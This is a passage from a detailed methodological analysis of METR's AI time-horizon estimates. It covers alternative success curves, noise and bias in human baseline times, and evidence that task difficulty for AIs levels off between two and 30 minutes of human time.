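The most direct way to fix curves that are too flat is to give every AI the same slope. Barry first tried a penalty that pulls slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the penalty got stronger, so Barry increased it to the limit, where all AIs share one slope and differ only in their time horizon.

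Some of the other curves allow for occasional slips. One multiplies the logistic prediction by 0.995, so the prediction never exceeds 99.5% and the penalty for a single failure never exceeds 5.3. Barry based this "reliability ceiling" loosely on research in which people failed trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Estimating the ceiling from the data instead can give a badly wrong value. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* tried this using the average success rates of all the AIs, and got a ceiling of 70% when they excluded the SWAA tasks.

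The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

where x is b(log h − log t), as before. With a slope parameter of 1, both curves predict about 80% success on a task a quarter as long as the time horizon. On a task one four-hundredth as long, the logistic curve predicts 99.75% and the Cauchy curve 94.7%. Failures on easy tasks are thus much less surprising under the Cauchy curve and do less to flatten it.

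Another variant keeps the reliability ceiling but also assumes that repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found strong evidence of this. If attempts were independent and METR's curves were right, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Six failures on the same easy task should therefore count for less than six failures on different tasks.

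Barry also changed the penalty to the squared difference between the prediction and the result. This can never exceed 1, so when an attempt fails, a 99.9% prediction of success is penalized little more than a 98% prediction. The remaining methods don't assume a fixed shape for the success curve. A rolling average, for example, estimates the success rate at a given task length from all tasks within a factor of two of that length. Minute-long tasks then have no effect on the estimate at 12 hours, but that estimate depends on only a handful of long tasks.

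Barry's figures imply the following estimates for Opus 4.6 under four of the curves:

| Success curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's choice) | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.3 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

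The shared slope makes the largest difference of the four. It is about 0.84, steeper than the 0.6 fitted to Opus 4.6 alone, and the steeper curve has much the same effect as Barry's invented successes.

Across all the reasonable methods, the estimates for Opus 4.6 vary by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The variation is generally smaller for other AIs. Barry did not spend long on each method and warns that some may contain mistakes.

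A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the 95% interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6, whose upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, so Barry considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the curve. But a new selection of tasks could raise or lower the estimate, while most of the other curves lower it. The choice of curve therefore makes the published 50% horizons of the strongest AIs more likely to be too high than too low.

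### Which curve predicts best

A more flexible curve will usually fit the data more closely, so Barry compared how well the curves predicted results left out of the fit. For each AI and each task family, Barry fitted the curve without that AI's attempts at any task in the family, then predicted the results of those attempts. Barry left out whole families because tasks within a family are so similar.

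The shared slope gave the best predictions, whether Barry used squared error or METR's usual penalty. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions came next, with about equal accuracy. These included the version with the regularization error, so this test would not have revealed the mistake.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four measures of error, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the shared slope had lower error than METR's separate slopes in 11 of the 12 combinations.

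The exception matters for the 50% horizon. Two of the four measures assess the horizons directly, one at around 50% and the other at around 80%. The 50% measure counts how often an AI failed a task shorter than its horizon or passed a longer one. METR's separate slopes did better on this measure when every task had equal weight, but the shared slope did better under the two weightings that give less weight to large task families. The case for a shared slope is therefore stronger for the whole curve than for the 50% point.

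Barry had also tried splines, flexible curves made of smoothly joined pieces, but these did not beat the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI. A single spline shared by all the AIs predicted better than the shared-slope logistic.

The success of the shared slope suggests that METR's data are too noisy to measure each AI's slope well. The slopes may really differ, but estimating them separately adds more error than it removes. This casts doubt on any result that depends on those differences, such as the 840,000-year human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. A shared slope of 0.84 also makes every AI's 80% horizon about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate.

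### Success rates of 99%

The curves disagree most about very high success rates, which matter for anyone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised. The Weibull curve is a good example. It comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, and it treats failing a task like a death:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length of task that an AI can survive, and k sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant. If k is less than 1, the risk falls the longer the AI has lasted. (The minutes are those a person would need, so this is a loose description of what happens during an AI's run.)

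In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave up his earlier proposal that an AI agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI, usually around 0.6, which means the risk falls as the task goes on. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% time horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

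Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two are similar around the 50% point, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible a priori, and concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Even the logistic curve gives very short 99% time horizons. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope parameter of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds, and a twentieth of that would be about one second.

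METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks could distort the result. TH1.1 has 82 tasks of up to four minutes. If a fault made one of them impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed on only 98.8% of them, which is below 99%.

### The trend under other curves

The METR employee's refit with a straight line also gave an exponential trend. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 replied that a straight line affects the estimates in much the same way as a logistic curve. That is a fair point, since tasks far from the 50% point influence its position in both fits.

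The refit that relied on tasks of similar length avoids this objection. The commenter who made it checked task lengths in one-minute steps and added a length to the AI's confidence set whenever the data could not rule out a 50% success rate at that length. The middle of the set was the estimate. The resulting trend was similar to METR's, even though tasks of very different lengths had little influence on each estimate.

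shash42 suggested an even cruder rule, which is to sort the tasks into bands by length and take the start of the first band in which an AI's success rate falls below 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of its attempts in the one-to-two-hour band and none in the next, so this rule would put its time horizon at two hours instead of 59 minutes. That is a large change for one AI, but only a single doubling on the chart. shash42 expected that the trend would still be exponential.

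Lowering the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to eight would lengthen the doubling time measured over seven years by only about a week, but the choice of curve has a much larger effect on the doubling time between neighbouring releases. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimates rose from 293 to 719 minutes, a doubling every 1.9 months. Using the shared-slope estimate of about 500 minutes for Opus 4.6 and leaving Opus 4.5 unchanged would give a doubling time of 3.2 months. That figure is only a rough guide, because the shared slope would probably change the Opus 4.5 estimate too.

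These refits are good evidence against the claim that the logistic curve creates the exponential trend. They are not enough to tell whether Opus 4.6's time horizon is 8 or 12 hours, because the curves differ most where METR has the fewest tasks. All of them also assume that METR's human times are correct, and Barry was less sure about the errors in those times than about the choice of curve.

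## What errors in the human times do to the horizons and the growth rate

METR treats each human time as exact in its calculations, whether four people completed the task or an expert estimated how long it would take. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66) use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid baseline. The seconds-long SWAA tasks all have baselines, so about 40% of the longer tasks rely on experts' estimates.

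Errors in the human times can distort the results even if human time is the right measure of difficulty. The effect depends on how the errors vary across tasks. They may be independent, so that some tasks look too long and others too short. They may multiply every time by the same factor, or they may grow with task length, which stretches the scale.

### How noisy the times are

Barry measured the noise in the human times for METR's note on modelling choices. For baselines, Barry compared each person's time with the task's average, using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true time. About 80% of the estimates that METR had made before anyone completed the task were within a factor of four.

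In Barry's fit, the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n attempts divides the 0.78 by √n, so with three successful attempts, the range that covers 80% of errors shrinks from a factor of 2.7 either way to a factor of 1.8. An estimate is less precise than a single timed attempt, with almost twice the variance.

The figure for estimates may be optimistic, because Barry could check only tasks that somebody had completed, and experts may estimate times less accurately for tasks that nobody completed. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, recalled hearing that only 60% of the estimates checked were within a factor of three, whereas Barry's figures imply about 70%.

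### A uniform shift and an error that grows with length

A uniform error moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR had recorded every task at twice its true length, every AI would have twice the time horizon, but the doubling time would be the same.

Some of METR's conventions have roughly this effect. In a note for METR, Kwa writes that the choice of convention for human times has an effect of more than 1.25-fold, and that applying one convention consistently mattered most.

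An error that grows with task length does change the slope. The table shows three imaginary AIs released a year apart. The last column assumes that METR records the right time for 15-minute tasks, but twice the true time for one-hour tasks and four times the true time for four-hour tasks.

| Release | True time horizon | Every human time doubled | Error grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
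| One year later | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Two years later | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |

In general, suppose that the recorded time is c × t^(1+k), where t is the true time. The constant c is a uniform shift and k sets how fast the error grows with length. Putting this into the success curve gives

- a recorded time horizon of c × h^(1+k);
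- a recorded slope parameter of b/(1 + k);
- a recorded doubling time equal to the true one divided by 1 + k.

In the table's last column k is 0.5, so a doubling time of six months appears to be four. If k were negative, meaning that long tasks were recorded as too short, growth would look slower than it is.

The stretched curve fits the AIs' passes and fails exactly as well as the true one. Only better human times could reveal the error, because further testing of AIs on the same tasks would not distinguish the two curves.

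The size of k depends on the range over which the error builds up. A fourfold error between 15 minutes and four hours gives the 0.5 in the table. If the same error built up evenly over the 10,000-fold range of METR's tasks, k would be only 0.15, and a true doubling time of seven months would appear to be 6.1 months. The long-range argument for the trend makes the same point, but it doesn't apply to a growth rate measured over the last year or two.

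### What independent errors do

When errors in the human times are independent, overestimates and underestimates cancel in the middle of the task suite but not among the longest tasks, because the longest recorded times are the most likely to be too high.

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take four hours and ten that really take 16. METR records 80% of each group correctly, 10% at four times the true length and 10% at a quarter of it. It would then list 12 tasks at 16 hours, four of which really take four hours. An AI that passes 60% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks would pass about 33% of those 12. Its success curve would be too high for long tasks, and if the curve crossed 50% near 16 hours, its time horizon would be too long.

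The 80% horizon moves the other way. Some hard tasks have recorded times that are too short, so the AI fails at lengths where it would normally succeed. Those failures flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

When Kwa and colleagues multiplied the human times by random factors in early 2025, the forecast hardly changed. The strongest AI in that first paper had a time horizon of about an hour, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. By 2026 the strongest AIs had time horizons close to the top of that range.

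### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the noise from the human times and refit the curves. Barry instead used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds more noise, observes the effect and projects it backwards:

1. Barry set the existing noise at a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for a task with n successful baselines, 1.05 for an estimate, and zero for the SWAA tasks.
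2. Barry added random errors to the human times in several different amounts, and created 200 altered datasets for each amount.
3. Barry fitted the success curve to every altered dataset and compared the new time horizon with the original.
4. Barry summarised the results with the formula new horizon/original horizon = e^(βλ). Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already present, and β measures how strongly the horizon responds.
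5. Barry set λ to −1, which stands for taking the existing noise away. This divides the original horizon by e^β.

For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or by 36%. This implies that doubling the variance of the noise had lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. Barry repeated the correction with other success curves and with METR's private tasks alone:

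| Success curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's choice) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The four curves differ much less after the correction. The shared-slope estimate hardly changes, probably because the other AIs' results largely determine the slope, so noise among the longest tasks cannot flatten the curve for Opus 4.6 alone. This is another reason to prefer the shared slope for AIs whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

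Barry's overall judgement is that noise in the human times could account for 25–40% of the Opus 4.6 horizon under METR's usual curve, but he warns against putting much weight on the figure. The method adds noise to the data, then extends the resulting trend back to data with less noise than anyone has. Doubling the variance sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Projecting those two results backwards gives a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%, and Barry says that nothing in this range can be ruled out. With local regression, which assumes no fixed curve, the noise sometimes left no point at which an AI's success rate was 50%.

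The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of AIs released before Opus 4.5. Independent noise can therefore act like an error that grows with task length, since it inflates only the newest points on the chart. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released a little under a year later, which is a doubling every 3.2 months. With Barry's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 3.9 months, still much shorter than seven months.

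### Noise or real differences in difficulty

The 80% horizon depends on whether the scatter in the data comes from errors in the human times or from differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a statistical model that includes such differences in difficulty, and uses it to estimate the task length at which an AI would pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15 minutes. The post treats the human times as known, and its author warns that this makes the published intervals too narrow.

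The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. The statistician thought the disagreement probably came from the tasks without baselines. If METR lists a ten-hour task at three hours, the AIs' failures make it look like an unusually hard three-hour task. The post's model treats this as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. The statistician had kept estimated tasks apart from baselined tasks and calculated the horizons from the baselined tasks only.

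METR's public data give only an average time for each baselined task, without the individual attempts. The post's author thought that outsiders who tried to model the noise from these averages would mostly get back their own starting assumptions. The two analyses put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's figure, so its level is much less certain than the 50% horizon's.

### Capping the longest tasks

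Barry also ran a cruder check by lowering every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. Barry chose that limit because several of the tasks very probably take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent AIs fell by 10–15%, while those of older AIs and the 80% horizons changed less.

Shortening the human times was bound to lower the horizons somewhat. But a few AIs still had time horizons above eight hours, so exaggerated times for the longest tasks cannot be the main reason their estimates are high. A count by Cotra also supports this conclusion. Of 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

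The cap misses errors further down the scale. If a two-hour task has a recorded time of six hours, the cap leaves it alone.

### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

Barry's corrections concern the horizons of individual AIs. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, also covers the doubling time. It accounts for three things that METR's calculation leaves out: the small number of attempts behind each average, how rough the estimates are for tasks that no one completed, and the failed attempts.

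The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, or at most about three weeks for a doubling time of seven months.

Accounting for errors in the human times made the confidence intervals for the time horizons 14% wider. If this refers to the logarithmic scale, an interval from half to twice the estimate would now run from 0.45 to 2.2 times the estimate. That is a small change for such noisy data, but the human times still contribute an error about 55% as large as the one already there. This is because the variances of independent errors add (√(1² + 0.55²) ≈ 1.14). The choice of tasks contributes more error.

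An error shared by all the human times had a far larger effect on the horizons. If every time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size is plausible, because one standard deviation of Barry's noise for a single attempt is a factor of 2.2. This could happen if METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than the professionals they represent. More attempts by the same people would not reduce the error.

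### Counting the failed attempts

METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The later version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), adds that the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or to quit when another task offered better earnings. Such failures are of little use for estimating how long the task takes.

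Other failures do carry information. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third works for five hours without finishing. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.8 hours. In survival analysis, the third attempt would count as evidence that this person needed more than five hours. If attempts vary as much as Barry found, the best estimate of the typical time rises to 4.1 hours.

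When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the time horizons rose by 28–47%. Barry's correction for Opus 4.6 is similar in size but lowers the horizon. The two corrections are compatible, because Barry dealt with random scatter around the recorded times and ErnestScribbler with a bias in the times themselves. Nobody has published an estimate that includes both. The size of ErnestScribbler's correction depends on how many of the failures reflected the length of the task, and METR has reason to think that a good share did not.

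The bias is probably worst for long tasks, because Kwa and colleagues say baseliners often succeeded on them less than half the time. The researchers therefore have less confidence in the times for these tasks, expect them to be too short, and say the pace of improvement may be underestimated as a result. People almost always succeeded on the SWAA tasks, however. If the correction left GPT-2's horizon unchanged and lengthened that of Opus 4.6 by 47%, it would add about 0.6 doublings to the 14.4 between them and shorten the doubling time by 4%, which is within ErnestScribbler's limit of 10%.

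### Who attempted the hardest tasks

METR's stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that might change the doubling time by more. If someone who works twice as fast as the others completes a task in four hours, METR records four hours for a task that would have taken the others eight. If average people did the short tasks and fast people did the long ones, the recorded times would compress the scale (a negative k), and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

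ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. An adequate test would need a record of which person made which attempt. An analyst could then fit

log time = task length + person's speed + noise

and estimate the speeds from people who had attempted some of the same tasks. The overlap may be thin, because people made only about four attempts each in the full HCAST collection. If the fast and slow groups had no tasks in common, directly or through other people, the data could not separate a hard task from a slow worker.

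Familiarity with the work may also distort the scale. Kwa and colleagues timed METR's own engineers and outside baseliners on problems from METR's codebase, and describe two in detail. An engineer fixed the easier one in five minutes, while a baseliner took 81. On the harder one, the engineer took 20 minutes, and the baseliner spent 113 without producing a fully acceptable solution. The harder problem took the engineer four times as long as the easier one, but the baseliner only 1.4 times as long. Two problems are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that switching to experts' times need not change every task's time by the same factor.

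### The longest tasks and the speed-up of 2025

The recent growth rate is most vulnerable to errors in the human times for tasks of eight hours or more, nearly all of which are estimates rather than baselines. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* predicts that baselines will be too short and estimates too long. Since harder tasks more often have estimates, these errors would exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks and make progress look too fast.

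This concern is behind Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. In TH1.1, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.3 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.9 months. Suppose the recorded times are right for hour-long tasks but twice as long as they should be for longer tasks, making the horizon of Opus 4.5 double what it should be. The corrected rise would be 1.3 doublings, or one every seven months, and the speed-up would disappear. If the recorded times for the longer tasks were instead half as long as they should be, the doubling time would be 2.7 months and the speed-up would be greater than it looks.

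A twofold average error is possible but not especially likely, because the experts would have to err in the same direction on most of the long tasks. ErnestScribbler's limit of 10% does not rule it out, because the variations did not include every bias that depends on task length.

METR could start with the tasks that have both an estimate and a baseline, and check whether the ratio between the two changes with task length. More baselines for the long tasks would be a better test. Suppose METR obtained three successful attempts on each of the 26 tasks of eight hours or more that have none. If the errors are as large as Barry found and independent between tasks, comparing these times with the estimates would determine the experts' average error to within a factor of about 1.6, which is enough to detect a twofold bias. METR could then refit the curves using the new times and its existing AI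 results, without running any AI again.

The work would be expensive. METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselines by the first paper, and people fail at long tasks more often than at short ones.

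## Whether equal multiples of human time mean equal gains in ability

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of the human time for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, which might not always be true even if every human time were exact. With the shared slope of 0.84 that Barry fitted, each doubling multiplies an AI's odds of success by 0.56, whether the task grows from two seconds to four or from eight hours to 16.

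Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time mean equal gains in ability in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in 79 families. The assumption holds reasonably well over most of the range of task lengths, but it fails between about two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AIs. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

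### Two fits that let difficulty bend

In METR's formula, the logarithm of human time stands in for a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replace it with a curve that the data can shape. In notation close to METR's,

p = σ(b(A − D(t)))

where A is the AI's ability and D(t) is the average difficulty, for AIs, of tasks that take people time t. An AI has a 50% chance of success where D(t) equals A, so that value of t is its time horizon. All AIs share the slope b. If D(t) is simply log t, the formula becomes the shared-slope logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian used for comparison because it predicts better than METR's separate slopes.

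Their first fit models D as a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can level off but never turn down. All 26 AIs share one spline, and each has only one number of its own, its ability, so results from all of them help show where difficulty rises quickly and where it doesn't.

The second fit uses item response theory and gives every task its own latent difficulty, which has three parts:

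- D(t), the average for tasks of that human time;
- an offset that all tasks in the same family share;
- an offset for the task itself.

The typical size of the offsets can change with task length. The family offset also replaces METR's square-root weights, since the fit now accounts directly for the similarity of, say, 16 crossword tasks. The calculation goes back and forth: it estimates the difficulties and abilities using the current curve, redraws the curve using those estimates, and repeats. To get an AI's success rate at a given length, it then averages over the easy and hard tasks that a new family might contain. (An earlier item response fit, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, was mainly about the shape of future growth.)

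### Repeated attempts that agree too often

The second fit also drops the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If they were, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets, but this happens in 83%.

Agreement as high as 60% may reflect the many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for a given AI. An AI with a 98% chance of success on a task will pass all six attempts 89% of the time. Near its time horizon, where its chance of success is about 50%, six independent attempts should all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Yet in METR's results, GPT-5's attempts all agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon.

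Some of this agreement arises because a task is harder or easier than its length suggests, which the latent difficulties account for. The rest is specific to one AI and one task. For example, an AI might pass a task every time because it knows a software library that others of similar ability don't.

By the standard formula, n attempts with a correlation of ρ carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In a variant fitted for METR (2026), Barry set ρ at 0.1, which makes six attempts equivalent to four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.7. Nguyen and Fithian made the correlation a parameter of the fit, so each attempt counts for less on tasks that an AI tried many times.

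### Tasks of two to 30 minutes

Both fits show the same flat region, between two and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time.

A simplified example shows what this does to time horizons. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between two and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Five AIs come out in turn, each one unit more able than the last:

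| AI | Time horizon with no flat region | Time horizon with a flat region |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Second | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Third | 4 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Fourth | 8 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| Fifth | 16 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |

Each AI improves on the previous one by the same amount of ability. With the flat region, though, the third AI's time horizon is 16 times as long as the second's, while the time horizon only doubles between the other consecutive AIs.

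The third AI is also less impressive than its 32-minute time horizon suggests. At a slope of 0.84, that horizon would normally imply a 91% success rate on two-minute tasks, but in this example the rate is only 64%, compared with 50% for the second AI.

Time horizons inside the flat region are also hard to measure. An AI halfway in ability between the second and third would have a time horizon of eight minutes. If its estimated ability were off by a quarter of a unit, its estimated time horizon could be anywhere from four to 16 minutes. Outside the flat region, the same error would change the time horizon by less than 20%.

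Nguyen and Fithian offer two charts for spotting regions where human time is a weak guide to difficulty. One plots each task's latent difficulty against its human time, with a fitted curve and a reference line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. At that slope, human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Human time is a weak guide where the curve is shallower than the line. This is the case between two and 30 minutes, although human time is a strong guide across METR's suite as a whole.

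The other chart plots each AI's predicted chance of success against its release date for seven task lengths, spaced about fourfold apart from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A straight-line fit spaces the seven curves almost evenly on a log-odds scale, whatever the data look like. In the new fit, the curves for four-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together. An AI with a 15-minute time horizon has only slightly better chances at every length than one with a four-minute horizon, a much smaller improvement than for other fourfold steps.

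### Possible causes of the flat region

The change from one task collection to another could be part of the cause, though nobody has tested this explanation. The SWAA tasks take people at most 30 seconds. The HCAST tasks start at about a minute and require an AI to work inside a computer environment. If operating that environment was the main obstacle for weaker AIs, a few extra minutes of work would have added little difficulty.

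Errors in the human times might also make difficulty seem to rise slowly across short tasks, even if the work itself gets steadily harder. The share of time that METR's baseliners spent on instructions and submission varied widely between these tasks, which could put them in the wrong order of length.

Nguyen and Fithian do not examine errors of this kind, so better timings of the short tasks could shrink the flat region. They list five conditions for a valid time horizon and assume that METR's suite meets three: the tasks represent real work, difficulty and ability can each be described by one number, and human time has a consistent meaning and is well measured. Their charts address the other two, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether the relation is the same at every length.

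### Which estimates change, and how strong the evidence is

The flat region mainly affects AIs of the GPT-4 generation. Nguyen and Fithian single out six AIs with METR time horizons of two to 15 minutes. Their observed success rates stay roughly level across the flat region, but the straight-line fit must still slope there. Some of the corrected time horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, a large change given how wide those intervals are.

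The three fitted curves are nearly identical for the strongest AIs, so the flat region is no reason to revise the latest time horizons. For the weakest AIs, the curves differ mainly in their tails, far from the 50% point.

To check whether the bend came from overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Both of their fits had lower average error than the straight-line fit on all 12 combinations of error measure and task weighting. In the measure for the 80% horizon, an AI's failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2, so the penalties are larger when the estimate is too long. Nguyen and Fithian averaged this score over thresholds from 75% to 85% because the score at any single threshold is noisy.

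They also compared the fits at every threshold, and the straight-line fit was worse at almost all thresholds above about 40%. Every proper scoring rule (a measure that rewards honest probabilities) is a weighted mixture of these threshold scores, so the straight-line fit's worse scores are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of measure.

The results for individual AIs are much less certain. Most of the improvement comes from AIs in the middle of the ability range, and for most individual AIs the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. The combined results are good evidence that the relation bends, but they do not give a precise new time horizon for GPT-4 or any other AI of its generation.

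Other researchers have used a straight line for the same relation. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers the difficulty of tasks from AIs' results on several benchmarks, then fits a line between difficulty and the logarithm of METR's human times. It uses this line to estimate how long people take on tasks from benchmarks that lack exact human times, including SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

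A straight line can summarise a range from seconds to many hours quite well despite a flat stretch in the middle. The flat stretch is a bigger problem for methods that calculate time from difficulty, as *BRIDGE* does. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AIs, an AI's results can't be used to tell whether a task takes two minutes or 30. If SWE-bench Verified's tasks have a flat region like METR's, the problem could be serious there, since the two shortest of the annotators' four time bands cover everything up to an hour.

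### Ability scores that almost match METR's horizons

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities without converting them to time. Because ability scores have no natural unit, the researchers shifted and stretched the scale to match the logarithms of METR's time horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect, with an R-squared of 0.996, and visibly closer than the match between METR's time horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's corrected ones.

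A high R-squared is easier to get when the AIs differ widely, but the match is also close in absolute terms. If the AIs were spread evenly over 14 doublings, an R-squared of 0.996 would mean a typical gap of about a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, which is much smaller than METR's margins of error.

Nguyen and Fithian explain the match by the small size of the flat region. An AI's estimated ability depends on its results on all the tasks, and for most of them a straight line is close to correct. METR's method therefore estimates ability well but makes errors when it converts some of those abilities into minutes. The match would not have held if the relation had been less straight.

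Both sets of numbers come from the same passes and fails, so their agreement does not independently confirm METR's results. The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, since both methods do little more than rescale a total score in different ways.

On METR's published chart, equal multiples of human time mean roughly equal gains in ability, even between two and 30 minutes, because the published time horizons closely follow the ability scores. The gains become unequal once the horizons are corrected to give the task length at which an AI actually has a 50% chance of success. If ability rises steadily, the corrected horizon climbs slowly to about two minutes, rapidly from there to 30, and then more slowly again.

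One reading of this favours METR. The steady rise on the chart corresponds to a steady rise in a standard measure of ability, so the trend does not depend on human time being a perfect measure of difficulty and would look almost the same without the human times.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a less favourable reading. They say that if the relation is truly curved, METR's estimate should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be valuable as a measure of ability. Holmes and Schmitt reach a similar view from their study of Project Euler problems, describing METR-style horizons as "compact, benchmark-specific success-vs-difficulty summaries" that depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the attempts available for each AI. On their data, METR's logistic curve and a model in which success decays exponentially with human time ranked the AIs very similarly, but gave time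 horizons that agreed only to within about an order of magnitude.

Both readings are right about different uses of the chart. It is a good guide to which AIs are more able and how steadily ability on these tasks has risen, but it is poor evidence that a GPT-4-era AI had a 50% chance of succeeding at four-minute tasks in particular. The flat region does not undermine the label for the newest AIs, although noisy human times still might.

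### What this means for growth and for longer tasks

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Their correction barely changes the doubling time measured over seven years, because it has little effect at either end of the trend.

A growth rate measured from the GPT-4 generation onwards is more sensitive to such corrections. The time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between GPT-4 (four minutes, March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours, February 2026). If GPT-4's corrected time horizon were two minutes, the doubling time would be 4.1 months, and if it were eight minutes, 5.4 months.

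The larger concern is about tasks longer than those in TH1.1, which end at 30 hours. The doubling time depends on two things:

doubling time = difficulty added by each doubling of human time / ability gained per month

Suppose AIs gain a quarter of a unit of ability each month and each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty. The time horizon then doubles every four months. If each doubling beyond 30 hours added only a quarter of a unit, the time horizon would double every month past that point. If each added two units, the doubling time would lengthen to eight months. On a chart of time horizons, the first case would look like a sharp acceleration in AI progress and the second like a slowdown, even though ability rose at the same rate in both.

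Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the roughly straight relation should hold for longer tasks. They sketch a hypothetical curve that changes shape for tasks longer than one day, and point out that checks based on a linear fit would miss the change. Adding tasks to a suite can also change the relation, even if the range of lengths stays the same. METR suspected this had happened with the tasks it added for TH1.1, which it chose without rigid selection criteria.

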